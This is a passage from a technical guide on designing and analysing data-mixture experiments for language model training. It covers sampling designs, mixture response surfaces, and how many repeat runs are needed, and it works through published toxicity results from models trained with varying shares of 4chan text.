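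An optimal design is only optimal if the assumed model is roughly right. Karl compared I-optimal designs with evenly spread points in simulations with two to four independent factors instead of mixtures. When both the true and fitted surfaces were quadratic, the I-optimal designs had 23% less prediction error than the evenly spread points. When the true surface had other shapes and Karl fitted a more flexible function, they had 57% more. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to how toxicity or misaligned choices respond to training data, so a safety experiment should keep some runs away from the points that are optimal for a simple model.

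### A simulated saving of 160 runs

Mao and Du tested I-optimal designs on the data from RegMix's 512 random mixtures. To avoid assuming in advance whether products of shares would matter, they averaged the logarithm of the I-criterion over the first-order and second-order models. In the resulting 512-run design, most shares are 0 and the rest cluster around 50% and 100%, whereas the random mixtures gave many sources small positive shares.

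By the I-criterion, the advantage was enormous. Under a second-order model with only the most useful terms, random designs of the same size had an average prediction variance about 13 times as high. To find out what this would mean for ranking mixtures, Mao and Du ran a simulation:

1. They took the second-order surface they had already fitted to all 512 RegMix runs and treated it as the truth.
2. For designs of 160 to 512 runs, they read off the surface's value at each chosen mixture and added random noise.
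3. They fitted the surface again to these artificial results and used it to rank 64 mixtures that Liu and colleagues had trained with 1 billion parameters.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times for each size of design.

About 350 designed runs were enough to rank the larger models as accurately as the original 512 random runs. Mao and Du summarize the reduction more cautiously as about 25%, which would mean 384 runs.

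A saving of 25 to 30% is much smaller than one would expect from the factor of 13, probably because the original runs already ranked mixtures so well that there was little room for improvement. An experiment that needs accurate values, such as the toxicity at a given share, might gain more. But the simulation can't show that the saving is real, even for loss, because the artificial results came from the same kind of surface that the design assumed. Mao and Du acknowledge that a threshold effect or a strong local irregularity could make their model too restrictive. They also assumed that researchers could train on any mixture, including a single source, at the same cost.

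A real test would be to train models on the designed mixtures and on an equal number of random ones, then compare how well the results from each set predict outcomes for new mixtures. This is practical with proxy models as small as those in RegMix, but nobody has run this test for a safety outcome.

### Random mixtures

Most data mixture experiments still draw their mixtures at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative shares that sum to one. It has a centre, which is often the natural proportions of the available text, and a concentration γ, which controls how tightly the mixtures cluster around the centre. If a source has the share a at the centre, its standard deviation across mixtures is

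√(a(1 − a) / (γ + 1))

If a source has a central share of 10%, a concentration of 1 gives its share a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Many mixtures will contain almost none of the source, and a few will consist mostly of it. A concentration of 100 reduces the standard deviation to 3 points, so the share will nearly always be between 3% and 18%. Even with many runs, an experiment at that concentration provides little evidence about the effect of a 0% or 25% share.

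One remedy is to sample mixtures at several concentrations. *MixAtlas* (2026), a method for choosing the training data of models that handle both text and images, does this for its pool of candidate mixtures. The pool combines low concentrations for specialized mixtures, high ones for nearly even mixtures, and Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly over the range of each variable.

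### Every source at its limit or absent

Baniecki and colleagues argue that random sampling is a poor design when there are many sources. They cap each source at about six times its natural share so that the large model never has to repeat text. To design a proxy run, they put the sources in random order and fill each to its cap until the token budget runs out. The next run uses the same order in reverse.

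If there are five sources, each capped at 40%, and the random order is C, A, E, B, D, the first run consists of 40% C, 40% A and 20% E. The second has 40% D, 40% B and 20% E. In every run, at most one source has a share between zero and its cap. Such mixtures are corners of the allowed region, so Baniecki and colleagues call the method vertex sampling.

They compared vertex sampling with Dirichlet sampling on web text divided into 24 topics, then on the same text divided into 288 combinations of topic and format. For each method, they trained 512 proxy models with the 24 sources and 1,024 with the 288. With 24 sources, all the functions they fitted ranked new proxy mixtures well under either method. With 288, the rank correlation never exceeded 0.39 for Dirichlet sampling, while vertex sampling did better with half as many runs.

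The caps explain much of this difference. At low concentrations, almost every random mixture exceeded the cap on some source, so the researchers had to reject it. They therefore raised the concentration to between 40 and 4,000, which kept the mixtures close to the natural proportions. As a result, scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, varied a fifth as much across these runs as across those with vertex sampling.

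Baniecki and colleagues then trained models with 1 billion parameters on the mixtures that each method recommended. The table gives their accuracy on HellaSwag and on ARC, a set of school science questions:

| Test | Sources | Natural proportions | RegMix | Olmix | LinMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 24 | 43.7% | 49.6% | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| ARC | 288 | 43.6% | 44.9% | 43.5% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag | 24 | 54.3% | 56.3% | 55.0% | 56.8% |
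| HellaSwag | 288 | 54.1% | 54.7% | 55.0% | 61.5% |

With 24 sources, LinMix's advantage is about one point, which may be chance because each number comes from a single training run. The HellaSwag result also depended on an adjustment that spreads the recommended mixture over more sources. Without that adjustment, LinMix scored 54.3%, the same as the natural proportions.

With 288 sources, LinMix beat Olmix by 6.5 points on HellaSwag, but the choice of proxy mixtures explains only part of the difference. When the researchers fitted their linear function to the Dirichlet runs, the recommended mixture scored 59.7%. That is 4.7 points above Olmix, and vertex sampling added the other 1.8. This is surprising given how badly the linear function ranked the Dirichlet proxy runs, and it suggests that a function can recommend a good mixture even when it fits the proxy runs poorly.

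A safety experiment will rarely have as many as 288 sources. With three to ten sources, the case for vertex sampling depends on a simpler argument about straight lines.

### A low point between the extremes

Suppose toxicity changes in a straight line with the share of forum text. The standard error of the line's slope is then

σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where tᵢ is the share in run i and t̄ is the average share. Runs far from the average contribute most to the sum, so the best place for them is at the two ends.

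The 4chan experiment spread its 12 runs evenly over six shares, which gives a sum of squared deviations from the mean share of 875. Putting six runs at 0% and six at 25% would have given 1,875, and only three runs at each end would have given 938. Half of the runs were therefore unnecessary for measuring a slope. Baniecki and colleagues prove more generally that if the effects are linear and all sources have the same cap, no other way of choosing mixtures does better on average than vertex sampling.

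But in the 4chan experiment, toxicity fell and then rose as the share of 4chan text increased. After DPO, the Toxigen score was 38.9 with no 4chan text, 27.5 with 10% and 29.3 with 20%. Someone who had trained only the 0% and 20% mixtures and drawn a line between them would have predicted 34.1 at 10% and concluded that adding 4chan text always reduces toxicity. Repeating the runs at 0% and 20% would have made that wrong conclusion look more certain.

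One share in the middle is enough to reveal the dip. A parabola through the scores at 0%, 10% and 20% has its lowest point at about 14%, within the 10 to 15% range that the full results support. But it predicts a score of 31.5 at 5%, where the measured score was 33.9. A parabola can fit the scores at any three shares exactly, so researchers need at least a fourth share to test whether a parabola is the right shape.

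A cap on the toxic share also lowers the middle share tested. The two-step lattice has 50:50 blends, so it tests toxic shares of 0%, 50% and 100% and would probably miss a dip at 12%. With a cap of 25%, the middle share is 12.5%, which would have revealed the dip. A cap close to the largest share anyone would consider therefore removes useless mixtures and moves the middle points to where the interesting changes may be.

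For the laboratory with two forums, the following nine mixtures would combine several shares of toxic text with a matched control (shares again in the order web, moderated and toxic):

| Toxic posts | Replacing web pages | Replacing moderated posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 / 0 / 0 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| 5% | 95 / 0 / 5 | 75 / 20 / 5 |
| 10% | 90 / 0 / 10 | 75 / 15 / 10 |
| 15% | 85 / 0 / 15 | 75 / 10 / 15 |
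| 25% | 75 / 0 / 25 | 75 / 0 / 25 |

The two columns end at the same mixture, so there are nine mixtures rather than ten. The left column measures the whole effect of replacing web pages with abusive forum text. In the right column, forum text always makes up 25% of the mixture, so the changes come mainly from toxicity. Comparing the two mixtures in the top row shows the effect of harmless forum text. If steerability improves just as much from 100/0/0 to 75/25/0 as from 100/0/0 to 75/0/25, toxicity did not cause the improvement.

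These nine mixtures lie on two lines and leave much of the triangle untested. Adding 50/50/0 and 50/25/25 would cover the remaining corners of the region with at least 50% web pages and test whether toxic posts have the same effect in a mixture with far more conversation.

The researchers can also use early results to choose which mixtures to train later, a sequential design that Mao and Du suggest. In this example, the laboratory could begin with 0%, 10% and 25% in each column, then add shares near any point where the slope of the outcome changes.

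### How many mixtures, and how spread out

Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of proxy runs that still leads to a good mixture. They varied the number of sources (6, 12, 18 and 24) and trained between one and five times as many proxy models as there were sources plus one. For each combination, they measured how far the recommended mixture fell short of the best one they had found. The shortfall depended almost entirely on the multiple, not on the number of sources itself, and from a multiple of three it was close to zero. Their rule is therefore

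number of runs ≥ 3 × (number of sources + 1)

That comes to 75 runs for 24 sources and 12 for three, although they didn't test fewer than six. Earlier researchers had expected the number of runs to grow with the square of the number of sources. It does grow that way for a second-order Scheffé model, which has 300 terms for 24 sources.

The rule requires few runs because it assumes a simple function for each task, c + exp(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …). Along any straight line through the simplex, this function only rises or only falls, so it cannot reproduce the dip in the 4chan results, however many runs are used to fit it. Chen and colleagues still found a best mixture in the interior because they averaged 52 such functions, some rising where others fell. For a single safety outcome that may have a low point, the rule gives at best a minimum number of runs.

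They also compared dense sampling, where every run includes every source, with sparse sampling, where some runs leave sources out. For web text divided into 24 topics, sparse sampling led to better models and more accurate predictions. For a set of curated sources, dense sampling was better in both respects. They suggest this is because some web topics are useless and should get a share of zero, whereas developers choose each curated source because it is useful.

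Safety experiments have another reason to leave sources out of some runs. The most common policy question is whether to remove a kind of text entirely, and a dense design never tests that. If the lowest toxic share in any run is 2%, the prediction for 0% is an extrapolation, and the first few toxic examples may affect the model more than the same number added later. Benign sources that every product will be trained on can stay in all the runs.

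Chen and colleagues found that centring the random mixtures on the natural proportions worked almost as well as using a centre chosen with good prior knowledge. The final models averaged 0.765 bits per byte across the tasks with the natural proportions and 0.763 with the informed choice. A poorly chosen centre did clearly worse, at 0.797. Natural proportions are therefore a safe default for a capability search, but in a safety experiment they can leave the source of interest with a tiny share. If abusive posts make up 0.1% of the available text, a design centred on that figure will hardly vary their share.

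Chen and colleagues' results on repetition caps favor a different approach from the one in *LinMix*. They wanted a final mixture that repeats no source more than four times. Applying that cap only when choosing the final mixture gave 0.765 bits per byte, while applying it to the proxy runs as well gave 0.786. They think the capped proxy runs covered too little of the simplex. This is another reason for a safety experiment to include one or two shares of toxic data above the highest that a developer would use, as Li and colleagues did.

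### Crossing mixtures with model size and post-training

The relationship between data mixture and toxicity in one small model with one post-training recipe may not hold for other models or recipes. Statisticians call conditions such as model size or post-training recipe "process variables", by analogy with the temperature at which a factory processes a mixture of ingredients. Mao and Du propose including model size as a process variable, so that the fitted surface shows whether the effect of a mixture changes with scale.

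*Sliced Space-filling Design with Mixtures* (Xiong, Qin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the most common design repeats the same set of mixtures under every combination of conditions. With the nine mixtures from the table, two model sizes and two post-training recipes, that makes 36 finished models. Only 18 need separate pretraining, because researchers can apply both recipes to copies of the same base model. A third recipe would add 18 finished models but no pretraining, whereas a third model size would add nine pretraining runs, probably the most expensive ones.

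If a base model is unusually toxic because of its seed, both of its post-trained versions may inherit the toxicity, so they are not two independent measurements of the mixture. Sharing base models makes the comparison between recipes more precise, because the seed affects both sides equally. It doesn't do this for the comparison between mixtures, so extra recipes can't replace repeat pretraining runs, and an analysis that treats all 36 models as independent will make the mixture comparison look more certain than it is.

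Xiong and colleagues propose another approach, called a sliced design. Each condition gets its own set of mixtures, chosen so that each set covers the region well and the combined sets cover it even better. Two model sizes with nine mixtures each would then test 18 different mixtures instead of nine. Repeating the same set does not improve coverage, as Xiong and colleagues show with a formula for how well a set of points represents a region.

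Training different mixtures at each model size has the disadvantage that no mixture appears at both sizes. To learn whether size changes the effect of toxic posts, researchers would have to compare two fitted surfaces, and an error in either could look like an effect of size. Training the same mixtures at both sizes allows a direct comparison, so it is the better choice when the main question is whether a result from small models holds in larger ones, or whether post-training reverses the order of the mixtures. Different mixtures are better when researchers expect size and post-training to matter little and mainly want to know in detail how results vary with the mixture.

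The two approaches also combine well. With a budget for four large models and twenty small ones, for example, a laboratory can train the large models on four of the twenty small-model mixtures and use the other sixteen to fill the gaps. Xiong and colleagues advise constructing the smallest set first when the sets differ in size, because sets chosen later tend to cover the region less evenly. The laboratory should therefore pick the four shared mixtures before the other sixteen. In the two-forum example, these four could be 100/0/0, 75/25/0, 90/0/10 and 75/0/25, which would test at the larger size whether harmless posts help, whether toxic posts help more, and whether 10% is still better than 25%.

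## How is a response surface fitted and read?

Researchers estimate the response surface at untested mixtures by choosing a type of function and adjusting its coefficients until it passes as close as possible to the measurements. The type matters because some commonly used functions can't have a low point, whatever the measurements are.

### Polynomials for shares that sum to one

The simplest choice for q sources is the first-order Scheffé model, where xᵢ is the share of source i:

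expected outcome = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_q x_q

Each coefficient is the prediction for a pure source, so the prediction for a blend is the average of the coefficients, weighted by each source's share. Ordinary regression would also include an intercept, a constant β₀, but here it would be redundant because the shares sum to one. Adding 5 to the intercept would change every prediction by the same amount as adding 5 to every coefficient, so the intercept and the coefficients could not be estimated separately from any data.

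The second-order model adds an interaction, βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, for every pair of sources. It needs no squared terms because the proportions sum to 1. With three sources, x₁ = 1 − x₂ − x₃, so x₁² = x₁ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, and the model already contains those three terms. For q sources, the model has q(q + 1)/2 terms, which is 6 for three sources and 153 for 17. Draper and Pukelsheim's *Homogeneous mixture models* also gives Scheffé's third-order model, which has 10 terms for three sources but 969 for 17, too many to estimate from the 512 runs in RegMix.

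Suppose a model trained only on web pages has a loss of 3.0, one trained only on code has a loss of 3.4, and the interaction is −0.8. In an equal blend, the product of the shares is 0.25, so the predicted loss is 3.2 − 0.2 = 3.0. A negative interaction means the blend has a lower loss than the average of its parts.

Diminishing returns alone can produce a negative interaction, so it is not by itself evidence of synergy. If the first tenth of code lowers the loss more than the last tenth does, the surface falls below the straight line between the two pure sources, and the fitted interaction is negative.

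### The RegMix runs, fitted again

Mao and Du fitted both models to the 512 RegMix runs. To test whether the interactions matter as a group, they compared the residual sums of squares (RSS), which add up the squared gaps between measured and fitted losses:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 136] / [RSS₂ / 359]

The second-order model has 153 coefficients, 136 of them for interactions. Subtracting the 153 from the number of runs leaves 359 residual degrees of freedom. The F statistic for adding the interactions was 6.5 (p < 0.001), and it would be about 1 if they had no real effect. The interactions removed about 71% of the squared error left by the first-order model, while 136 useless terms would have removed about 27%.

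The model's 136 interactions were too many to interpret, so Mao and Du refitted it with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. The refitted model kept all 17 sources and 63 of the interactions, 51 of which were negative. The four strongest interactions paired web text with scientific preprints (−2.62), biomedical articles (−2.36), court opinions (−2.31) and code (−2.24). These four sources look poor by their first-order coefficients and become useful only in combination with web text.

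Mao and Du conclude that much of the value of web text comes from complementing other sources. However, these runs measured loss on web pages. A model trained on no web text is bound to do badly on that measure, and adding a modest amount would improve almost any blend. With a different outcome measure, another source might be the main complement to the rest.

The first-order coefficients should be read with even more care. The lowest is for e-mails from the energy company Enron, and five sources have lower coefficients than web text. Taken literally, the coefficients imply that a model trained only on Enron's e-mails would predict web pages better than a model trained on web pages. Mao and Du warn against this reading. Sources with little text rarely got a large share in the RegMix runs, so their corners of the simplex are far from most of the measurements.

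The fitted surfaces still rank new mixtures well. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured losses, with 95% intervals in brackets. LightGBM is the tree-based function that Liu and colleagues preferred.

| Model size | First-order | Second-order with penalty | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) | 0.94 (0.91–0.95) | 0.99 (0.99–0.99) |
| 60 million | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | 0.99 (0.98–0.99) |
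| 1 billion | 0.88 (0.77–0.94) | 0.98 (0.95–0.99) | 0.96 (0.91–0.98) |

LightGBM is clearly better at the two smaller sizes. At 1 billion parameters the second-order polynomial is slightly ahead, but this is a tie because Mao and Du ranked only 64 mixtures and the intervals overlap. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they resampled only the test mixtures and kept the fitted functions fixed. For a safety experiment, the polynomial has the advantage that its coefficients show which sources interact, which is hard to extract from LightGBM's decision trees.

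### Why one exponential can't have a low point

Much of the work on loss uses exponentials instead of polynomials. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, first trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five blends of code and web text. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on either source, the logarithm of the remainder fell on a straight line when plotted against that source's share. They then trained on 32 blends of code, books and web text and tried four ways of extending the formula to more sources. They settled on what others call the log-linear law:

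outcome = c + exp(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_q x_q) = c + exp(A·p)

Here p is the list of shares, A is the list of coefficients, and c is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove. A source with a lower coefficient lowers the loss more. For q sources, the law has only q + 1 coefficients, or 18 for 17 sources.

This economy restricts the shape, which is why the law can't reproduce the dip in the 4chan results. Take any straight line through the simplex, starting at mixture p₀ and moving in a direction d, whose components sum to zero because the shares must still sum to one. After a distance s, the mixture is p₀ + sd and the predicted outcome is

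f(s) = c + exp(A·p₀ + s A·d) = c + K e^(κs), with K = exp(A·p₀) and κ = A·d

The curve's slope is κKe^(κs). Because K and the exponential are always positive, the slope has the same sign as κ everywhere, so the outcome can't fall and then rise.

Adding a second exponential removes the restriction. The slope is then κ₁K₁e^(κ₁s) + κ₂K₂e^(κ₂s), and if κ₁ is negative and κ₂ positive, it is zero at exactly one point:

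s = ln(−κ₁K₁ / κ₂K₂) / (κ₂ − κ₁)

The curve falls before this point and rises after it. A second-order Scheffé model is quadratic along any line, so it can have a low point too. Neither can reproduce an outcome that stays flat, jumps at some threshold and levels off again, because both bend in only one direction along a line.

Ye and colleagues knew that a useful law must allow a low point, since otherwise the best mixture would always be lopsided. They get one by adding up the losses on several kinds of text, each with its own exponential. That doesn't help with a single outcome such as toxicity. One of the forms they rejected would help, because it gives every source its own exponential:

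outcome = c + k₁exp(t₁x₁) + k₂exp(t₂x₂) + …

On eight new blends, this form predicted loss about as well as the log-linear law. Its average errors were 0.031 on code, 0.012 on books and 0.005 on web text, compared with 0.037, 0.007 and 0.008 for the log-linear law. They chose the log-linear law because it has fewer coefficients. For three sources, it needs four as written above, while this form needs seven.

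Even loss can have an unexpected minimum. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) fitted the log-linear law to six combinations of sources, and it explained about 99% of the variance. For another pair, books and C4 web pages, it explained only 56%, because past a certain share of books, adding more made the model worse at predicting books. The misfit hardly affected the choice of mixture (on one seed, the law recommended 17.6% books and a direct search found 20%) because this reversal occurred near the edge of the simplex, where the total loss was high anyway. In a study of toxicity, however, such a reversal may be what the researchers want to find.

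Other work also tries to derive the formula from theory. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) models sources as sharing basic skills but competing for a network's limited capacity to learn specialized ones, so raising one source's share leaves less capacity for the others. This model fits losses more closely than the earlier formulas, with fewer free coefficients. It doesn't cover post-training, so it offers little guidance on the shape of the response surface for toxicity after DPO.

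### Which function, and how far to trust its optimum

Almost every paper on mixtures proposes its own function and reports that it fits well. This is probably because the best function depends on the number of runs, as Chen and colleagues found when they compared several functions on 24 topics of web text. With 25 proxy runs, a sum of power laws called BiMix predicted new mixtures best. With 75 or more, the log-linear law did best, while LightGBM needed more than the 118 available runs to fit well. The log-linear law also did best when they fitted each function to 128 runs and trained 1-billion-parameter models on the recommended mixtures.

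They did not include a Scheffé model. With 24 sources, a full second-order Scheffé model has 300 coefficients, so fitting it without a penalty would not have worked. With three sources the model has only six terms, and a dozen runs are easily enough to fit them. A low point on the fitted surface is worth testing with three or four extra runs.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether to fit one function to the average of their 52 tasks or a separate function to each task. Predictions for new mixtures correlated with the measurements at 0.98 with separate functions, 0.96 with one function for each of three families of tasks, and 0.87 with a single function. The mixtures recommended by these fits scored 0.765, 0.777 and 0.774 bits per byte respectively (lower is better), so separate fits gave the best model too. A toxicity score similarly averages over insults aimed at different groups. If the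 groups insulted differ between data sources, a separate fit for each group may be worth trying, though each would use fewer prompts and therefore be noisier.

Once they had a surface, Chen and colleagues did not simply take its lowest point. They minimized

predicted outcome + λ Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / p₀ⱼ)

where p₀ is the mixture with natural proportions. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero at the natural mixture and grows with distance from it. If the natural mixture is 70% web, 20% code and 10% forum posts, moving to 60/20/20 gives a divergence of 0.046. With λ at 0.05, the new mixture has to improve the prediction by at least 0.0023 bits per byte to be worth it.

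Although the penalty worsened the predicted score, it improved the trained model. A search for the lowest point of a fitted surface tends to find places where the fit is too optimistic, often far from the well-measured mixtures. A search for the least toxic mixture carries the same risk, but it would need a new λ, since 0.05 means something quite different on a toxicity scale from 0 to 100. Someone who only wants to draw the surface should leave the penalty out.

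### Five toxicity scores

The DPO results of Li and colleagues are small enough to work through by hand. The least-squares quadratic for the average Toxigen scores, with t for the percentage of 4chan text, is

score = 39.46 − 1.705t + 0.0592t²

The fitted quadratic has zero slope at t = 1.705 / (2 × 0.0592) = 14.4, where the predicted score is 27.2. The table compares the quadratic with the best-fitting single exponential, which also has three coefficients.

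| 4chan text | Measured | Quadratic | Single exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.86 | 39.5 | 39.2 |
| 5% | 33.91 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| 10% | 27.45 | 28.3 | 29.3 |
| 15% | 26.88 | 27.2 | 28.1 |
| 20% | 29.34 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| 25% | not reported | 33.8 | 27.4 |

The exponential explains 89% of the variance, but its predicted optimum is as much 4chan text as possible. The quadratic explains 97%, and its predicted optimum is 14%. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence that a function has the right shape near the optimum.

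The 14% estimate is imprecise. Fitting three coefficients to five scores leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. Leaving out one score at a time and refitting moves the minimum to anywhere from 13.6% to 17.2%. The highest value comes from leaving out the 20% score, the only one well above the minimum. A 90% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 26%. The 95% interval starts at 11% and has no upper end, because at that level the five scores don't quite rule out a straight line.

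Real Toxicity Prompts scores put the minimum at 13.7%, with a narrower 95% interval of 12% to 16%. The agreement is encouraging, but both sets of scores come from the same trained models, so an unlucky seed at one share could have shifted both curves. All these intervals also assume that the true curve is a quadratic, which is symmetric about its minimum. Toxicity may well fall steeply and then rise slowly, in which case the quadratic would put the minimum in the wrong place.

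It is safer to report a range of shares than a single best share. The fitted Toxigen score stays within one point of its minimum from 10.3% to 18.5%, so a developer would have little reason to prefer one share in that range to another on toxicity alone. Researchers should set the tolerance, here one point, before they fit anything, and base it on the smallest difference that would matter in use.

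Rewriting the same curve as a Scheffé model shows why its coefficients shouldn't be read as forecasts for pure sources. With shares as fractions, the coefficients are 39 for C4, 461 for 4chan and −592 for their interaction. Read as a forecast, the 4chan coefficient would predict that a model trained only on 4chan posts scores 461 on a scale that ends at 100. When 4chan makes up between 0% and 20% of the data, the Scheffé model gives the same sensible predictions as the original curve.

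### Testing the shape

Misfit has two possible causes, random variation between runs and a function of the wrong shape. Repeat runs separate them, because two runs on the same mixture can differ only through chance. With n runs on m different mixtures and p coefficients, the standard test for lack of fit is

F = [S_fit / (m − p)] / [S_repeat / (n − m)]

S_repeat is the sum of the squared differences between each run's result and the average for its mixture. S_fit is the sum of the squared differences between those averages and the fitted function, with each squared difference counted once for every run of that mixture. A large F means the function misses the averages by more than chance would explain.

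Assuming that each DPO score averages two models, there are ten runs, five shares and three coefficients. The quadratic's S_fit is 7.1, so the numerator is 7.1 / (5 − 3), or about 3.6. Li and colleagues report only the averages for DPO, so the denominator is unknown. The quadratic would fail a 5% test if the ratio exceeded 5.8, which would require a standard deviation between seeds below about 0.8 points. With so few runs, passing would be only weak evidence that the quadratic fits.

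A sum of two exponentials would have five coefficients here, as many as there are shares. The numerator of the fraction would then be zero divided by zero, so the curve's shape could not be tested. Testing the shape requires more distinct mixtures than coefficients, and repeat runs of the same mixture don't count toward that number.

Residual plots are a more informal check. Chen, Hu and colleagues plotted the errors of a linear law for three sources against the product of each pair of shares. A trend would mean that the law is missing an interaction. They found no clear trend, but noted signs of a small interaction in a few plots, which would take more runs to confirm.

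The most convincing check of a fit is to predict the result for a mixture left out of it, preferably one where the candidate functions give different predictions. At 25% 4chan text, the quadratic predicts a score of 33.8 and the exponential predicts 27.4. Li and colleagues trained models with 25% 4chan text but report DPO results only up to 20%. Running DPO on those models would show which prediction is closer, without any new pretraining.

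### Toxicity and ability on one map

A low-toxicity mixture is of little use if the model becomes much worse at everything else. After DPO, the loss on ordinary web text at the five shares was 2.71, 2.70, 2.73, 2.74 and 2.75. A straight line fits these well:

loss = 2.702 + 0.0024t

As the share of 4chan text increases, fitted loss rises throughout, while fitted toxicity falls until the share reaches 14.4% and then rises. Any share above 14.4% is therefore worse than 14.4% on both measures. The table shows the lowest fitted toxicity achievable under different limits on loss.

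| Highest acceptable loss | Shares within the limit | Lowest predicted Toxigen score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.71 | up to 3.3% | 34.4 |
| 2.72 | up to 7.5% | 30.0 |
| 2.73 | up to 11.7% | 27.6 |
| 2.74 | up to 15.8% | 27.2 |

Relaxing the loss limit from 2.71 to 2.72 lowers the toxicity score by more than four points, while the last step lowers it by less than half a point. Someone who cares about both loss and toxicity would probably choose a share near 12%, below the share that minimizes toxicity. These shares are approximate because Li and colleagues report loss to two decimals, and an error of 0.005 in loss shifts each share by about two percentage points.

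With three sources, researchers can draw the contour lines of both surfaces on one triangle and shade the mixtures that meet both limits. Readers who would accept a higher loss can then redraw the boundary.

The shading should also reflect uncertainty. One way is to add random noise of realistic size to the measured outcomes, refit both surfaces, repeat this a thousand times, and count how often each mixture meets both limits. A mixture that meets them in 950 refits is a much safer choice than one that meets them in 550, even if the original surfaces put both mixtures inside the region. The noise for the two outcomes should come from the same repeat runs, since a seed that makes a model more toxic may also change its loss.

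### Letting the surface choose the next run

Bayesian optimization uses the uncertainty in a fitted surface to decide which mixture to train next. It usually fits the surface with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar mixtures have similar outcomes but does not fix a formula in advance. For each untested mixture, the Gaussian process gives a predicted outcome μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near existing runs and large far from them.

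A common rule is to pick the mixture with the highest expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the best outcome so far, counting a worse result as zero. If b is the best outcome and lower is better,

EI = (b − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (b − μ)/σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best toxicity score is 27. One candidate lies next to it, with a prediction of 27 ± 0.5, and another lies in an unexplored area, with a prediction of 29 ± 4. The expected improvements are 0.20 and 0.79. The rule picks the second, although its predicted score is worse, because it has a fair chance of turning out much better.

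Runs on larger models cost more, so *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) divides the expected improvement by the cost of the run and chooses the mixture and the model size together. If the second candidate needed a run ten times as expensive, this method would choose the first instead. It reached the best performance on ability tests 2.6 times faster than traditional methods that combine cheap and expensive runs.

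Expected improvement is a rule for finding a minimum, so it concentrates runs near one as the search progresses. A researcher who wants to know how toxicity varies across the whole region should instead choose the run that most reduces the surface's average uncertainty, which is I-optimality applied one run at a time. Noise can also mislead the search, because the lowest score so far may be the result of a lucky seed. If the search treats that score as exact, it will try to improve on a value that no mixture can reach on average. Using the lowest predicted score as b, rather than the lowest measured one, reduces this problem.

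## How many repeat runs does a result need?

Suppose a model trained with 10% forum text scores three points lower on toxicity than a model trained with none. The mixture may be the cause, but scores also vary between runs on the same mixture. Researchers need to know how much scores vary by chance, and they need enough runs on each mixture to distinguish the gap from that variation.

### Six sources of variation

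| What differs | How to measure its effect | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Change only the seed for the weights | Full runs |
| Data order | Change only the seed that shuffles the text | Full runs |
| Documents sampled | Draw new documents from the same sources in the same shares | Full runs |
| Checkpoint | Score the last few saved versions of one run | None |
| Post-training seed | Repeat post-training on one base model | Post-training only |
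| Test questions and prompts | Resample or reword the questions, or generate answers again | None |

The first three are the most expensive to measure, but they determine whether another training would give the same result.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of starting weights and data order. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, five models for each kind of variation. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the gap may be due to chance, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small disturbance was enough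 to cause most of the variation between runs. If that holds here, fixing only the starting weights or only the data order removes little of the noise.

Choosing new documents seems to change accuracy about as much as changing the training seed. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) drew five samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three web collections and trained a 400-million-parameter model on each sample. Accuracy differed little between samples from the same collection. When they used selection methods to choose the documents, a new selection changed accuracy about as much as a new training seed. For models with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters, the standard deviation across three training seeds was mostly below half a point for the average score on seven tasks, but reached 1.4 points for the average score on four others.

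Training runs sometimes fail. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with different starting weights and data order. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, whose loss jumped during training and whose final scores were unusually low. If a fifth of all runs failed like this, 36% of two-arm comparisons with one run per arm would include at least one failed run. The true rate may be much lower, since the other 48 runs were fine. Researchers should still inspect every loss curve and, before they see any safety scores, decide what would justify replacing a run.

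Individual answers can also differ between runs even when average accuracy is stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models with different seeds and found a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5, even though overall accuracy was similar.

*ReScraper* (2026) is a good example of what repeat runs can establish when comparing datasets. Yu, Yan and colleagues cleaned the same web pages in two ways and trained five models with 400 million parameters on each version. The average scores on 22 ability tests were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of 0.0039 and 0.0036. Every model in the first group beat every model in the second, and a t-test gave p < 0.001.

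They also compared their method with others, running each method once. At this size, their method led the runner-up by 0.007, while the standard error of a difference between two single runs is about 0.005. That lead alone could easily be due to chance, but their method also came first at two larger sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Post-training also adds noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) finetuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed had accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between datasets and recipes, all of them smaller than this 7.7-point range. The median length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words in the same three runs. Noise can be far greater for one outcome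 than for another, so researchers have to measure it separately for each.

### Bias, harmfulness and refusal

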